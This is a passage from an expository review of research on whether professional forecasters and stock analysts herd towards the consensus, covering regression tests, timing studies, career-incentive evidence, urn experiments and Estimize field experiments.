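The slides also compare the model with a version in which nobody conforms. Satopää and colleagues had 471 sets of forecasts from the European survey, each about a single outcome, and allowing for conformity improved the fit in 58% of them. A harder test is to leave out one forecaster at a time and predict the missing forecast from the others. Allowing for conformity then helped in only 45% of the European sets and 57% of the 232 American ones. It helped in 79% of the 134 European sets where estimated conformity was above 0.3, but the pattern was already strongest in those sets, so this result is little evidence of how common conformity is.

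The 19% figure also depends on the model's assumptions, including that r can't be negative. The method therefore can't detect a desire among forecasters to stand out, and chance variation in the estimates will tend to push their average above zero.

The model also assumes that all forecasters of an outcome have equally precise information. If half of an honest group hasn't read the latest news, those forecasters will tend to be less certain and further from the public signal than the rest, which could look like conformity.

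Finally, the model assumes that forecasters know how good their information is. If they do, conformity should make their distributions too wide. But Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, report that US forecasters' distributions for inflation are too narrow. Ranges that should contain the outcome 95% of the time contained it only 72–85% of the time, depending on how they calculated the ranges. Forecasters could still be conforming to some extent, since overconfidence would narrow their distributions and might hide the effect of conformity.

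### Does public news predict forecast errors?

Broer and Kohlhas test whether forecasters read public news correctly. They fit the equation

outcome − forecast = a + δ × (public signal).

If a forecaster uses the signal well, their errors are unrelated to it, so δ is zero. If δ is negative, forecasts are too high after high signals and too low after low ones, which Broer and Kohlhas call overreaction. A positive δ means underreaction.

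Conformity alone doesn't produce either result. Suppose everybody expected inflation of 2%, a new report points to 4%, and the shared evidence as a whole now implies 3%. Each forecaster combines that 3% with her private signal. Over many such occasions, the private signals also average 3%, so the forecasts average 3% however much weight she gives each. A conforming forecaster's forecasts stay too close to 3%, but they aren't too high or too low on average.

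If all forecasters misread the shared evidence in the report as implying 3.5%, their forecasts will be too high on average. The report then predicts their errors, even if no forecaster cares what the others say. Morris and Shin use "overreact" differently, to mean giving public news too much weight relative to private signals, which this test doesn't detect. Broer and Kohlhas show that a wide range of strategic motives, including the wish to stand out, would leave δ at zero.

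Broer and Kohlhas applied the test to forecasts of US inflation one year ahead, made between 1970 and early 2020. For the consensus in the previous survey, δ was −0.19, so when that consensus was one percentage point higher, forecasts were on average 0.19 points higher relative to the outcome. Forecasters also overreacted to past inflation, but underreacted to changes in the exchange rate and to unemployment. Broer and Kohlhas took most of their economic indicators from a list published by the European Central Bank, which limited their freedom to pick signals that gave striking results.

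A general tendency to overreact to news can't explain this mixture either, because it would make δ negative for every signal. Broer and Kohlhas suggest that forecasters overrate their own information and underrate other people's. Suppose the consensus typically rises by half a point when inflation is going to rise by one point. A forecaster who thinks others know very little might expect the consensus to rise by only a quarter of a point. When she sees the consensus rise by half a point, she infers that inflation will rise by two points instead of one.

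But the forecaster also thinks the consensus is less reliable than it is, so she gives it too little weight. In the model, the first mistake matters more when signals are precise and makes forecasters overreact, while the second matters more when signals are imprecise and makes them underreact. The survey results show roughly this pattern.

The results are less stable than this explanation might suggest. For inflation half a year ahead, forecasters underreacted to the previous consensus, with δ at 0.11. For output growth, δ was 0.20 over the whole period, which could easily be due to chance, but −0.58 after 1992. The forecasters also couldn't consult fifty years of later data, as researchers can, to learn how inflation would respond to each signal.

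Broer and Kohlhas also found that individual forecasters revise too much. When a forecaster raised her inflation forecast by one point, the new forecast was on average about 0.2 points too high. Broer and Kohlhas note that models of herding usually predict revisions that are too small, but that prediction depends on how the old forecasts were formed. In the conforming group above, each forecaster starts from her private signal and moves halfway to the public signal when she should move only a third of the way, so a third of her revision is excessive. Neither large revisions nor a predictable response to public news therefore settles whether forecasters are conforming.

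### Overconfident, or trying to stand out?

Gemmi and Valchev think Broer and Kohlhas got mixed results because they used the whole public signal instead of the part that surprised forecasters. Only the surprise should cause a revision. Gemmi and Valchev isolated the surprise and took account of each forecaster's total revision. They found that US forecasters consistently gave the previous consensus too little weight.

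They attribute this to anti-herding, using a version of Morris and Shin's model in which r can be negative, meaning that forecasters want to differ from one another. Forecasters also neglected the previous consensus more than they neglected new official figures. This fits a desire to be different, because the consensus shows forecasters what their rivals predicted.

The unbiased forecasts used for comparison came from the Federal Reserve. Its staff have less reason to compete for attention because the Fed publishes its internal forecasts only after five years. But they may also be better informed or less overconfident than other forecasters, so competition may not explain the difference.

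If forecasters try to stand out, they may improve the consensus while making their own forecasts worse. In the honest group above, the shared error has a variance of 0.25. If r were −1, forecasters would give the public signal a weight of one third instead of one half, and the variance would fall to 0.11. Each forecaster would make larger private errors, but those cancel in a big group. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that strategic reporting makes the consensus 30–100% more precise than the average of forecasters' true beliefs.

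Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, used a different public signal: the latest official figures. The US survey's questionnaire prints these beside the spaces for the new forecasts, so respondents almost certainly see them. Each forecaster's surprise is the official figure minus her forecast of it from a quarter earlier. Adam and colleagues used the surprises in 14 economic variables to split each revision into a response to public news, a response to the forecaster's earlier beliefs and a remainder, which they took to reflect private information.

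Forecasters gave too much weight to their earlier beliefs for every variable and at every horizon. They usually underreacted to public news, but overreacted to it for some variables. They nearly always overreacted to the rest of their information. Adam and colleagues found that overconfidence in private information could reproduce these results if forecasters underestimated the typical error of their private signals by a factor of two to five.

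To check that the remainder reflected private information, they replaced each forecaster's remainder with the group's average, which should contain less private error. As they expected, this made the forecasts more accurate.

Adam and colleagues don't claim to know why forecasters rely so heavily on private information, and they accept that a wish to stand out could be the reason. Overconfidence in private information and a wish to stand out can lead to identical forecasts, as they can for company analysts. In Morris and Shin's formula, an honest forecaster who thinks her private signal's typical error is half its true size publishes the same number as one who knows the true size but wants to stand out, with r = −3.

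## Evidence from timing and career incentives

Company analysts publish forecasts on different days, and databases record the dates, so researchers can see who revised first. But a forecaster who revises second hasn't necessarily copied the first.

A forecaster who revises after others may just have been slower to act on the same news. If an analyst called Ian reads company statements on the day they come out, and his rival Ruth reads them a few days later, his revisions will predict hers for years, even if she has never heard of him.

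### Measuring how far one analyst moves towards another

In *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?*, Cohn and Juergens (2014) tried to separate influence from this kind of delay. They looked for sequences in which one analyst forecasts a company's profit, a different analyst publishes the next forecast for that company, and the first analyst later revises. In their example, the first analyst forecasts $1.00 per share, the second forecasts $1.10, and the first then revises to $1.03, closing 30% of the 10-cent gap.

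She may have read Ian's forecast and given it some weight. Or 3 cents of the 10-cent gap may reflect news that came out between her first forecast and his, and the other 7 may reflect his own analysis. In that case she would move to $1.03 after reading the news, even if she never opened his report.

These explanations make different predictions about what happens when Ian publishes sooner after Ruth. The shorter the interval between their forecasts, the less news can appear in it. If such news is the only link between them, the share of the gap that Ruth closes should fall towards zero as the interval does. Cohn and Juergens therefore fitted the equation

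share of gap closed = α + β × (days between Ruth's first forecast and Ian's).

They interpret α, the share of the gap an analyst would close at an interval of zero, as influence, and β as the effect of one day of common news. They give each pair of analysts its own α and report the average, in case weaker analysts tend to publish just after stronger ones.

Cohn and Juergens started with 1,428,647 forecasts of US companies' annual profits from 1983 to 2009. These yielded 247,032 sequences in which the second forecast came within 60 days of the first. In just under a third of these sequences, Ian published again before Ruth revised, and the researchers handled these cases in three ways.

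| If Ian publishes twice before Ruth revises | Average share of gap closed | α (influence) | β (per day) | α as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use Ruth's next revision anyway | 0.396 | 0.316 | 0.006 | 80% |
| Assume Ruth stood by her forecast | 0.287 | 0.216 | 0.005 | 75% |
| Leave the sequence out | 0.438 | 0.364 | 0.005 | 83% |

By these estimates, Ruth moves her forecast by 0.21 to 0.36 cents for each cent of difference between Ian's new forecast and her old one. A 10-cent gap would move her as far as 45 to 70 days of common news. With that gap, an interval of ten days and the figures in the first row, she would move 3.8 cents on average, 3.2 because of Ian's forecast and 0.6 because of news.

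Individual analysts vary a great deal around these averages. In more than a third of the sequences, the first analyst moved away from the second analyst's forecast. Small gaps also produce extreme values. For example, an analyst who goes from $1.00 to $1.07 after a colleague forecasts $1.01 has moved by 700% of the gap. Cohn and Juergens limited the effect of these values by capping the highest and lowest 5%, and they got a similar estimate when they used only the values' ranks.

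When their forecasts are a day apart, analysts close about a third of the gap. They would close almost none of it if they moved together only because they read the same news at different speeds, so this is substantial evidence against that explanation.

### When an announcement comes between two forecasts

To interpret α as influence, Cohn and Juergens must assume that news doesn't cluster between forecasts that are close together. Clustering before both forecasts isn't a problem, since Ruth and Ian then both know the news when they publish. But suppose Ruth publishes the day before the company announces its quarterly results, and Ian publishes the day after. Their forecasts are only two days apart, but the most important news of the quarter came out in between.

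If this happens often, α will be too high. For example, if 40% of the forecasts that follow another within a day or two respond to an announcement made in between, and the announcement accounts for three quarters of the gap in those cases, Ruth would close 30% of the gap on average without any influence from Ian.

Cohn and Juergens see no reason why news should cluster in this way, especially since forecasts take time to prepare. But they point out that analysts can send short notes within minutes or hours of an announcement. An analyst who can respond that quickly to a colleague can respond as quickly to the company's announcement.

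As a check, Cohn and Juergens removed forecasts made within five days of a quarterly earnings announcement. This left 209,641 sequences, and α barely changed, at 0.307. Quarterly results are therefore unlikely to explain the finding. Other announcements, such as a change in the company's own profit guidance, could still matter, and Cohn and Juergens acknowledge that major news is hard to define and date systematically.

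They also measured intervals in minutes for 150,261 sequences in which the second forecast came within 48 hours. The estimates of influence were only slightly lower, at 0.20 to 0.32. The 48-hour limit leaves less time for unrelated news to appear by chance, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that Ian published quickly because of an announcement.

Ruth may also have underreacted to older news. Suppose a company cuts its guidance on Monday, and Ruth lowers her forecast on Tuesday by only half as much as she should. Ian publishes on Wednesday and allows for the full effect. Ruth later works through the details and lowers her forecast the rest of the way, to Ian's number. No news came out between Ian's forecast and her second one, so someone looking only at that interval can't tell that she was slow rather than following Ian. The economists that Adam and colleagues studied usually underreacted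 to public news in this way, and company analysts may do so too.

### What Ruth learns after Ian publishes

Another problem arises if Ian knows something that will become public later. Suppose he has spoken to the company's suppliers. He sees Ruth's forecast of $1.00 and publishes $1.10 the next day, which is his honest best estimate. If he uses his information well, the company's profit will on average be $1.10. Ruth never reads his forecast, but over the next ten weeks she learns enough from the company's announcements to move her forecast 30% of the way to the eventual profit, which on average takes it to $1.03.

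Ian hasn't influenced her. He was right early, and the news that later reached her tended to confirm what he already knew. His forecast came only a day after her previous one, so the equation would count her whole revision as influence. It adjusts for the time before his forecast but not for the time after it, when she could still receive news, and the median time between an analyst's revisions was 70 days.

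How much of α this explains depends on how much analysts learn between revisions. Another of Cohn and Juergens's checks suggests that it doesn't explain all of α. They kept only the 39,593 sequences in which no other analyst published between Ian's forecast and Ruth's revision. Ruth probably revised sooner in these cases, which would have left less time for news to confirm Ian's view, but α was still 0.261. Even so, influence may account for less of the gap closing than the claimed 75–83%.

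Their comparison of three periods is also consistent with analysts influencing one another. Estimated α rose from 0.281 in 1983–1991 to 0.346 in 1992–2000, then fell to 0.287 in 2001–2009. In the early 1990s, electronic databases began to let analysts see one another's forecasts almost immediately. In late 2000, the US rule Regulation Fair Disclosure stopped companies from giving private information to selected analysts, so analysts could probably learn less from one another's forecasts.

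But some of the differences between analysts fit both explanations. Analysts at top-ranked brokerages had an estimated influence of 0.351, compared with 0.278 for analysts elsewhere. Analysts whose forecasts were usually above the consensus had an estimated influence of 0.223, compared with 0.367 for the others. Colleagues may trust well-placed analysts and discount habitual optimists. Or later news may match well-informed forecasts more often than forecasts that are habitually too high.

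*Balancing Act* gives more direct evidence of influence because the researchers knew which analysts had gained better information and roughly when. A company that borrows from several banks jointly must give them private financial information, and analysts at those banks seem to benefit from it despite rules meant to prevent this. After such loans, analysts at other firms became more likely to move their forecasts towards those of the better-informed analysts. The researchers found no such change when they repeated the test with false loan dates set two years before the real ones.

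They also used internet records to see how often analysts searched companies' regulatory filings. Searches rose mainly among analysts who did not follow their better-informed rivals, so those who did probably hadn't found the same facts themselves.

### Following a recommendation

Analysts' recommendations to buy or sell shares may also reveal less of their private information than their profit forecasts do. Welch (2000), in *Herding among security analysts*, found that one analyst's recommendation significantly influenced those of the next two analysts. He traced the effect to short-lived information in the latest revisions. The next two analysts could have learned it from the first or read it elsewhere a little later.

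Welch's evidence about the consensus is harder to explain by shared news. If analysts join the consensus because good evidence supports it, they should join more readily when it is right, whether they found that evidence themselves or learned of it from colleagues. But the consensus did not influence analysts more strongly when it correctly predicted how share prices would move. Welch concluded that analysts herd towards the consensus based on little information.

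However, share prices are a poor test of whether the consensus rested on good evidence. Investors act quickly on public news, so prices may already reflect it by the time analysts publish. A consensus based on sound public evidence might then fail to predict later price changes.

Delayed reading also complicates the interpretation of another study that uses share prices. *Do Analysts Herd?* (Jegadeesh and Kim, 2010) found that prices react more strongly when an analyst's new recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves closer. Jegadeesh and Kim inferred that investors recognise herding and discount it. But an analyst who reads Monday's news on Friday will also move towards colleagues who acted on it on Tuesday, even if she copied nobody. Investors already know the news by Friday, so they have little reason to react to her revision.

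### Are inexperienced analysts more cautious?

An analyst may follow a colleague simply to make a more accurate forecast. To find out whether analysts also do so to protect their careers, researchers have compared analysts who have more to lose professionally with those who have less.

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. The same was true after forecasts far from the consensus, even when accuracy was the same. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised more often. This is broadly what reputational herding theory predicts, since employers know less about a novice, so a single mistake can change their opinion more.

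But honest novices would also stay closer to the consensus if they had weaker private information. Suppose public evidence has a precision of 2 and a novice's private signal has a precision of 1, as in the earlier growth example. She should give her signal a weight of one third. An experienced analyst whose signal has a precision of 2 should give it a weight of one half, and his forecasts will typically be 22% further than hers from what the public evidence implies. *Forecast Dispersion and the Price Impact of Macroeconomic News* uses a model of this kind, in which experienced analysts have better private signals and career worries don't affect forecasts.

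The evidence on dismissals is harder to explain in this way. It suggests that novices have a reason to avoid bold forecasts, whether or not they act on it. Employers might have a sensible motive for dismissing bold novices, because luck has a large effect on accuracy over a short record, and a bold forecast from somebody with weak information is more likely to be a mistake. Dismissals alone wouldn't make experienced analysts bolder than novices, because removing the bold novices would leave the cautious ones to become experienced.

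Cohn and Juergens found no evidence that analysts early in their careers were more easily influenced. Analysts with less than two years' experience closed an estimated 28.7% of the gap because of influence, and more experienced analysts closed 30.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cohn and Juergens also found no evidence that being easily influenced affected analysts' careers. Influencing others did seem to help, since influential analysts were more likely to appear later in *Institutional Investor* magazine's list of the best analysts.

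These results don't necessarily contradict those of Hong and colleagues. Suppose novices and experienced analysts both close 30% of the gap between their forecast and the consensus each time they revise, but novices revise every 35 days and experienced analysts every 70. If the consensus stays the same, after 70 days the experienced analysts will have closed 30% of the gap and the novices 51%. The novices will be closer to the consensus even though they are no more easily influenced. Publishing late would also bring them closer, because they would have had time to read the news and their colleagues' forecasts.

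Experience is a rough measure of career worries, because an experienced analyst whose brokerage is about to close may worry more than a novice with a secure job.

### Older economists and anonymous surveys

In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (final version 2002), Lamont used two decades of year-end forecasts from *Business Week* to test whether economists become bolder as they grow older and more established. He found that such forecasters made more radical forecasts, which were generally less accurate. Lamont had worked for a forecasting firm for two years, and The University of Chicago Magazine quotes his view that what forecasters "get paid for is their reputation".

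Lamont found that more experienced forecasters stand further from the consensus and are less accurate. Better private signals alone could explain their distance from the consensus, but would also make them more accurate. Declining skill, noisier forecasts, or overconfidence that grows with age could explain both results.

One way to test the reputation explanation is to look at forecasters whose names the public doesn't see. Stark did this in 1997 in *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, using the survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and his results contradicted Lamont's. He argued that a difference in method between the two surveys could explain both sets of results. Anonymity is an obvious candidate for that difference, because a bold forecast can't impress clients who don't know who made it.

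But record-keeping may explain part of the contrast. Rangvid, Schmeling and Schrimpf, in *Higher-Order Beliefs Among Professional Stock Market Forecasters*, point out that some identification codes in US surveys stay with an investment bank when its forecaster changes. A code that has been in a survey for twenty years may therefore belong to somebody who joined the bank last year. Even if forecasters do become bolder with age, this would make the effect harder to detect in such a survey.

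Rangvid and colleagues studied a German survey that tracks individual forecasters but publishes only their average forecast. From December 1991 to October 2008, 453 forecasters said whether they expected share prices to rise, fall or stay the same over the next six months. When the previous consensus was two standard deviations higher, a forecaster was about 14 percentage points more likely to predict a rise in US share prices (the usual probability was 39%). Younger and less experienced forecasters relied more on the consensus.

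Young forecasters can stay closer to the consensus even when outsiders can't check their individual forecasts. Rangvid and colleagues conclude that reputation can't be the reason, though some forecasters may have given the same forecasts to their employers or clients. They suggest that forecasters look at the consensus because investors' expectations affect share prices. In support of this, they found that the consensus mattered about 10% more to forecasters whose pay depended on beating a market benchmark, and about 20% less to those whose pay depended on absolute success.

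That explanation is much weaker for a company's reported profit, which doesn't rise just because investors expect it to. The younger forecasters may also have had less information of their own, or taken longer to act on news that the previous consensus already reflected.

### When brokerages merge and analysts change jobs

Ideally, a researcher would change analysts' incentives without changing their information. Mergers between brokerages come closer to this than comparisons between young and old analysts. When two brokerages that cover the same company merge, the new firm rarely needs two analysts for that company. The number of analysts covering the company then falls for reasons that have little to do with its prospects.

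*Do financial analysts herd?* uses such mergers to test for an incentive to herd. In its underlying theory, as the number of forecasters grows, forecasts bunch more tightly if analysts want to be close to one another and spread out if they want to differ. One way to see why is to suppose that the consensus is an average that includes the analyst's own forecast. If she has only one rival, moving a cent away from him leaves her half a cent from the average. If she has 19 rivals who all make the same forecast, moving a cent away from them leaves her 0.95 cents from it, so an analyst who dislikes standing out has more reason to stay close in a large group.

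The study found evidence of an incentive to herd in forecasts made at different lengths of time before the outcome, and the evidence was stronger for companies that few analysts had covered before the merger.

But mergers can also change what analysts know, because when one analyst stops covering a company, the others lose a source of evidence. If honest analysts learn from one another's forecasts, they will then have less information in common and rely more on their own. Suppose the precision of the shared evidence falls from 2 to 1.5, while each private signal keeps a precision of 1. Each analyst should raise the weight on their private signal from one third to 0.4, which would make typical disagreement 20% larger even if no analyst minds standing out.

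This effect would also be stronger at companies with few analysts, since losing one of three matters more than losing one of thirty. The mergers are therefore better evidence that analysts' forecasts depend on one another than that analysts adjust their forecasts to fit in.

Changing employer also affects both incentives and information. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports strong herding after analysts move to a new job, possibly because they are unfamiliar with the workplace. Overall, the accuracy of their forecasts did not change significantly. If the newcomers had less time for their own research, using colleagues' forecasts sensibly could have protected their accuracy. Shading their forecasts towards the consensus for career reasons should have made them less accurate, though perhaps by too little to detect.

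*The Determinants of Financial Analysts' Performance* (Nguyen, 2019) also found more herding after a job change, using 312,242 forecasts from 2005 to 2016. Nguyen called a forecast bold if it differed from both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast. Analysts who had changed jobs made fewer bold forecasts, published later and revised less often. Investors also reacted less to their forecasts.

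She recognised that analysts who tend to herd may be more likely to change jobs, so she also studied analysts who moved because their brokerages had merged, and again found more herding. This makes it less likely that the analysts' own choices explain the result. But a merger can also lead to lost time, lost contacts and unfamiliar procedures, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these from those of career worries.

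Publishing later could itself make newcomers look less bold. Suppose the consensus is $1.00 when bad news comes out. The first analysts to respond forecast $0.90, and the consensus falls to $0.90. A newcomer who is still learning her firm's systems reads the same news two weeks later and also forecasts $0.90. Her forecast matches the consensus, so it isn't bold by Nguyen's definition, even though she did her own analysis.

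Hong and colleagues found that novice analysts revised their forecasts more often than experienced ones, while Nguyen found that analysts who changed jobs revised less often than their peers. Both studies treat their finding as part of herding. An analyst who herds might revise often because she keeps adjusting to her colleagues' forecasts, or rarely because she waits to see what they publish. The number of revisions is therefore weak evidence of herding unless the theory predicts whether herding analysts revise more or less often.

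Nguyen suggests that newcomers follow others partly because they are short of time. In *Analyst Distraction and Herding in Stock Recommendations*, Lin found that analysts herd less in their recommendations when events at other companies they cover temporarily distract them. Both could be right if newcomers rely on colleagues' forecasts instead of doing their own research, while distracted analysts don't even have time to read those forecasts. But distracted analysts may also miss public news, and their recommendations would then move less with their colleagues' even if analysts never influenced one another.

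## Experiments that hide or reveal other people's forecasts

When analysts change jobs or lose a colleague in a merger, their information changes as well as their incentives. An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same news and letting only a randomly chosen group see other people's forecasts.

Suppose a researcher sends a laboratory's test results to 200 AGI forecasters and lets a random half of them see one another's forecasts. The other 100 make blind forecasts, without seeing anyone else's. Both halves may revise because of the results, but random selection makes it unlikely that one half is much better informed than the other. If the blind forecasts move four years earlier on average and the rest move five, the best estimate is that seeing other forecasts added one year and that the other four would have happened anyway.

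Forecasters can influence one another without changing the average revision. If everybody who sees the forecasts moves towards the middle of the group, the average stays the same but the forecasts bunch together. A researcher should compare the spread of the forecasts as well as the average revision, and their accuracy once the outcome is known. She also needs many groups or many questions, because 100 people who see one another's forecasts don't provide 100 separate tests when one early mistake can spread to all of them.

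Another method is to ask each forecaster for a forecast before and after she sees the others' forecasts. If she changes her forecast and no news has come out in between, the cause is either what she saw or second thoughts. To measure how much people change their minds anyway, researchers can ask another group to forecast twice without seeing other forecasts.

### Guessing which urn

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, produced cascades with balls and urns. Participants had to guess which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each privately drew a ball and then announced a guess, knowing the earlier guesses but not the colours of the balls others had drawn. The experimenters paid those who guessed correctly.

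If one urn has two light balls for every dark one and the other has two dark balls for every light one, each draw points to the right urn two times in three, like Ann's and Ben's signals in the earlier example. If six people behaved as in that example, all six guesses would agree in 78% of rounds, compared with 9% if they couldn't hear one another.

The experimenters also knew what each person had drawn, which researchers never know about real forecasters. Someone who draws a dark ball but guesses the light urn after two others have guessed it has gone against her own evidence. Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the earlier guesses made it rational to ignore one's own draw. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment, added a version that rewarded people for conforming, and observed substantial cascades.

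People can make a run of identical guesses without being in a cascade. If the fourth person draws a light ball and guesses the light urn like everyone before her, her guess doesn't show what she would have guessed if she had drawn a dark one. *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Kariv, 2004) describes an experiment that addressed this problem by asking participants about their beliefs and giving them private signals of varying strength.

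### Do people follow others too much or too little?

The urn experiment can't fully answer this question. In *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck point out that participants in the standard design should follow the others as soon as one answer leads by two. Following a lead of one isn't necessarily a mistake either, so the only possible error is to follow others too little. Two reviews of such experiments found that people follow others only when they have a strong financial reason to, but those participants had little chance to follow others too much.

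In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) made both errors possible by giving some participants better information. Seven people guessed in public, each with a private signal that was right 67% of the time. Eight others saw these guesses and then guessed in private, with signals of three different qualities.

| How often the private signal was right | What Bayes' rule usually recommends if the latest public guess disagrees | What participants did |
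|---|---|---|
| 57% | Follow the guess | Trusted their own signals too much |
| 67% | Follow the guess | Followed fairly successfully |
| 86% | Keep to the signal | Followed the majority once it led by four or more |

The participants with the best signals would have earned more if they had not seen anyone else's guesses. March and Ziegelmeyer estimated that a run of public guesses, however long, contained at most as much evidence as two private signals, because later guessers were partly following earlier ones. Two signals that are each right 67% of the time give odds of 4 to 1. A signal that is right 86% of the time gives odds of 6 to 1, so a participant who has one should trust it over the public guesses. But if she counts four public guesses as four separate signals, she gets odds of 16 to 1 against her own signal and follows the others.

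Double counting can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, participants saw other people's signals instead of their guesses, and those with the best signals still gave in too easily. People also differed in the first experiment, where successful learners, conformists and people who relied too much on their own signals were about equally common.

In an experiment by Cavatorta and colleagues, participants took turns choosing whether to invest. They could see how many others had invested, but not how many had declined or whether they were first to choose. A participant who saw no investments should still have acted on a good signal. In groups of 10 and 19, however, participants who saw no investments usually declined, which suggests that they read too much into the absence of investment. When participants saw enough investments to justify ignoring a bad signal, they invested less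 often than they should have. A forecaster who sees that no colleague has revised after some news faces a similar problem, because the colleagues may have judged the news unimportant or may not have read it yet.

### Paying people to look able

Roider and Voskort (2016), in *Reputational Herding in Financial Markets*, tested for reputational herding by changing what participants could gain from appearing capable. The 90 participants at Heidelberg University, mostly students, chose between assets rather than making forecasts.

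One of two assets, A and B, would be worth 10 points and the other nothing. Three investors bought in turn, and each saw what the earlier ones had bought. Able investors' signals were right 90% of the time, and weak investors' signals 50% of the time. Investors didn't know which type they were, so each had to treat their own signal as right 70% of the time.

If the first two investors have bought A but the third investor's signal points to B, her signal cancels one of theirs, so A has a 70% chance of being the valuable asset. But the price of A has risen to 9.3 points, so buying it would lose her 2.3 points on average. She should buy B, which costs 3 points and has a 30% chance of paying 10, because she would break even on average.

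In the second round, some participants became employers, who saw the purchases and outcomes and then bid for the investors. The winning bidder earned 20 points if the investor was able. In theory, the third investor could expect a wage of about 6.2 points if she bought B and 10 points if she copied the others. The extra 3.8 points exceed the 2.3 she loses by copying, so she should now copy.

Sixty people played investors in both rounds, and each made two choices of this kind per round. They copied in 57 of 120 choices in the round without employers and in 50 of 120 in the round with employers. The prospect of a better wage didn't measurably increase copying.

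Participants may have copied in the first round because they wanted to pick the valuable asset and overlooked its price. Asset A had a 70% chance of being the valuable one, but buying it lost money on average.

The experiment is a weak test of what happens in real careers. Everyone played the round without employers first, so habits from that round may have carried over. The stakes were also far lower than for an analyst who fears dismissal. The third investor's net gain from copying was only about 1.5 points, or 30 euro cents, paid only if a random draw selected that choice.

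### Estimize users who looked first

In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) studied forecasts of real company profits on the website Estimize. A third of the users were financial professionals, and the others included many students and people who worked in technology. Estimize awarded prizes, and gave users points for forecasts more accurate than the Wall Street consensus.

The website had a page for each earnings release, which is a company's announcement of its quarterly profit. The page listed past profits, the Wall Street consensus, the Estimize consensus and every user's forecast. Website records showed whether a user had viewed the page for more than five seconds before forecasting.

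The observational part of the study covers 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings releases by 730 companies between March 2012 and March 2015. For the average release, 36% of the forecasts came from users who had looked at the page first.

Da and Huang ran the regression that Chen and Jiang had used for company analysts. For users who hadn't looked at other people's forecasts, 42% of a forecast's distance from the Estimize consensus turned out to be error, compared with 15% for users who had. Both groups' forecasts were on average too far from the consensus, so neither group herded in the sense of being biased towards it. Da and Huang use "herding" more broadly, to mean giving any weight to other people's forecasts.

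Users who had looked at other people's forecasts had errors about 0.7 cents smaller than others forecasting the same profit, or 0.3 cents smaller after allowing for lasting differences between individuals. But the consensus was less accurate when more people had looked. Da and Huang estimated that its error would be 3.8 cents larger if everybody had looked than if nobody had, a big difference given a median error of 3 cents.

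### How better forecasts can make a worse consensus

Suppose a company's profit will be 100 cents per share and three users have private estimates of 90, 106 and 110. If they can't see one another's forecasts, they publish those estimates. If they can, each user after the first publishes a number halfway between her own estimate and the average of the earlier forecasts.

| | Forecasts hidden | Forecasts visible |
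|---|---|---|
| First user | 90 | 90 |
| Second user | 106 | 98 |
| Third user | 110 | 102 |
| Consensus | 102 | 96.7 |
| Average squared error of the forecasts | 78.7 | 36 |
| Diversity | 74.7 | 24.9 |
| Squared error of the consensus | 4 | 11.1 |

The second and third users both get closer to the truth by looking, but the consensus misses by 3.3 cents instead of 2. Diversity here is the average squared distance between the forecasts and their consensus, and the last three rows always satisfy

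squared error of the consensus = average squared error of the forecasts − diversity.

When users look at one another's forecasts, the average squared error and the diversity of the forecasts both fall. The consensus gets worse if diversity falls by more than the average squared error.

In the example, less of the error cancels out when the forecasts are visible. The first user's estimate is too low, and it makes up 62.5% of the consensus instead of a third because the others partly copy it. If the three private estimates are equally reliable and their errors are unrelated, making the forecasts visible raises the consensus's average squared error by 39%.

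Da and Huang found signs of this in the Estimize data. Early errors were more likely to persist in the final consensus when more of the later users had looked at the page. Forecasts that users made after looking were also less diverse.

However, when Da and Huang compared the average forecast of users who had seen other people's forecasts with the average of those who hadn't, the second was more accurate for 59% of releases. Group size could explain some of this, because a typical release had about 7 forecasts from users who had looked and 13 from users who hadn't. If all the errors were equally large and unrelated, an average of 13 forecasts would beat an average of 7 about 60% of the time even if looking had no effect. Surprises that affect all forecasters make their errors related and reduce this advantage, so group size may not explain the whole result.

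Users also chose whether to look at the page, and those with little information of their own may have been more likely to look. This would make their forecasts less diverse even if the page had no effect on them.

### The 2015 experiments

To remove that choice, Da and Huang worked with Estimize in the second and third quarters of 2015 to hide forecasts from some users. They randomly selected companies, and then randomly selected some of the users who opened those companies' pages. These users could still see past profits and the Wall Street consensus, but not the Estimize consensus or any other user's forecast.

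Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours of it by another user who could see the full page. They kept the 103 earnings releases that had at least 15 pairs. The two groups of forecasters had similar experience and past accuracy, and their averages for each company contained the same number of forecasts.

Users who could see other forecasts gave less weight to their private information. Their forecasts varied about 11% less than the blind ones, though that difference could just about be due to chance, and were individually more accurate by about a quarter of a cent. But the consensus of the blind forecasts was more accurate for 62 of the 103 releases. Da and Huang report a probability below 0.0001 of getting this result by chance. That seems too small, since a fair coin would come up heads at least 62 times in 103 tosses about 2% of the time. The evidence still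 favours the blind consensus, but less strongly than their figure implies.

In the pilot, which covered 13 of the 103 releases, the website revealed the hidden information after a user made a blind forecast and let her revise, so Da and Huang could also compare each user's forecasts before and after. In the 104 cases they analysed, users closed about half the gap between their blind forecast and the Estimize consensus. They didn't move noticeably towards the Wall Street consensus, which they could already see when they made the blind forecast. Many revised within ten minutes, so fresh company news is an unlikely explanation. This is more direct evidence of influence than Cohn and Juergens could get from the dates of analysts' forecasts.

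For 10 of the 13 companies, the consensus of users' blind forecasts was closer to the actual profit than the consensus of their revised forecasts. It was further away for two companies and equally close for one. Individually, however, the blind forecasts were less accurate than the revised ones for 10 of the 13 companies.

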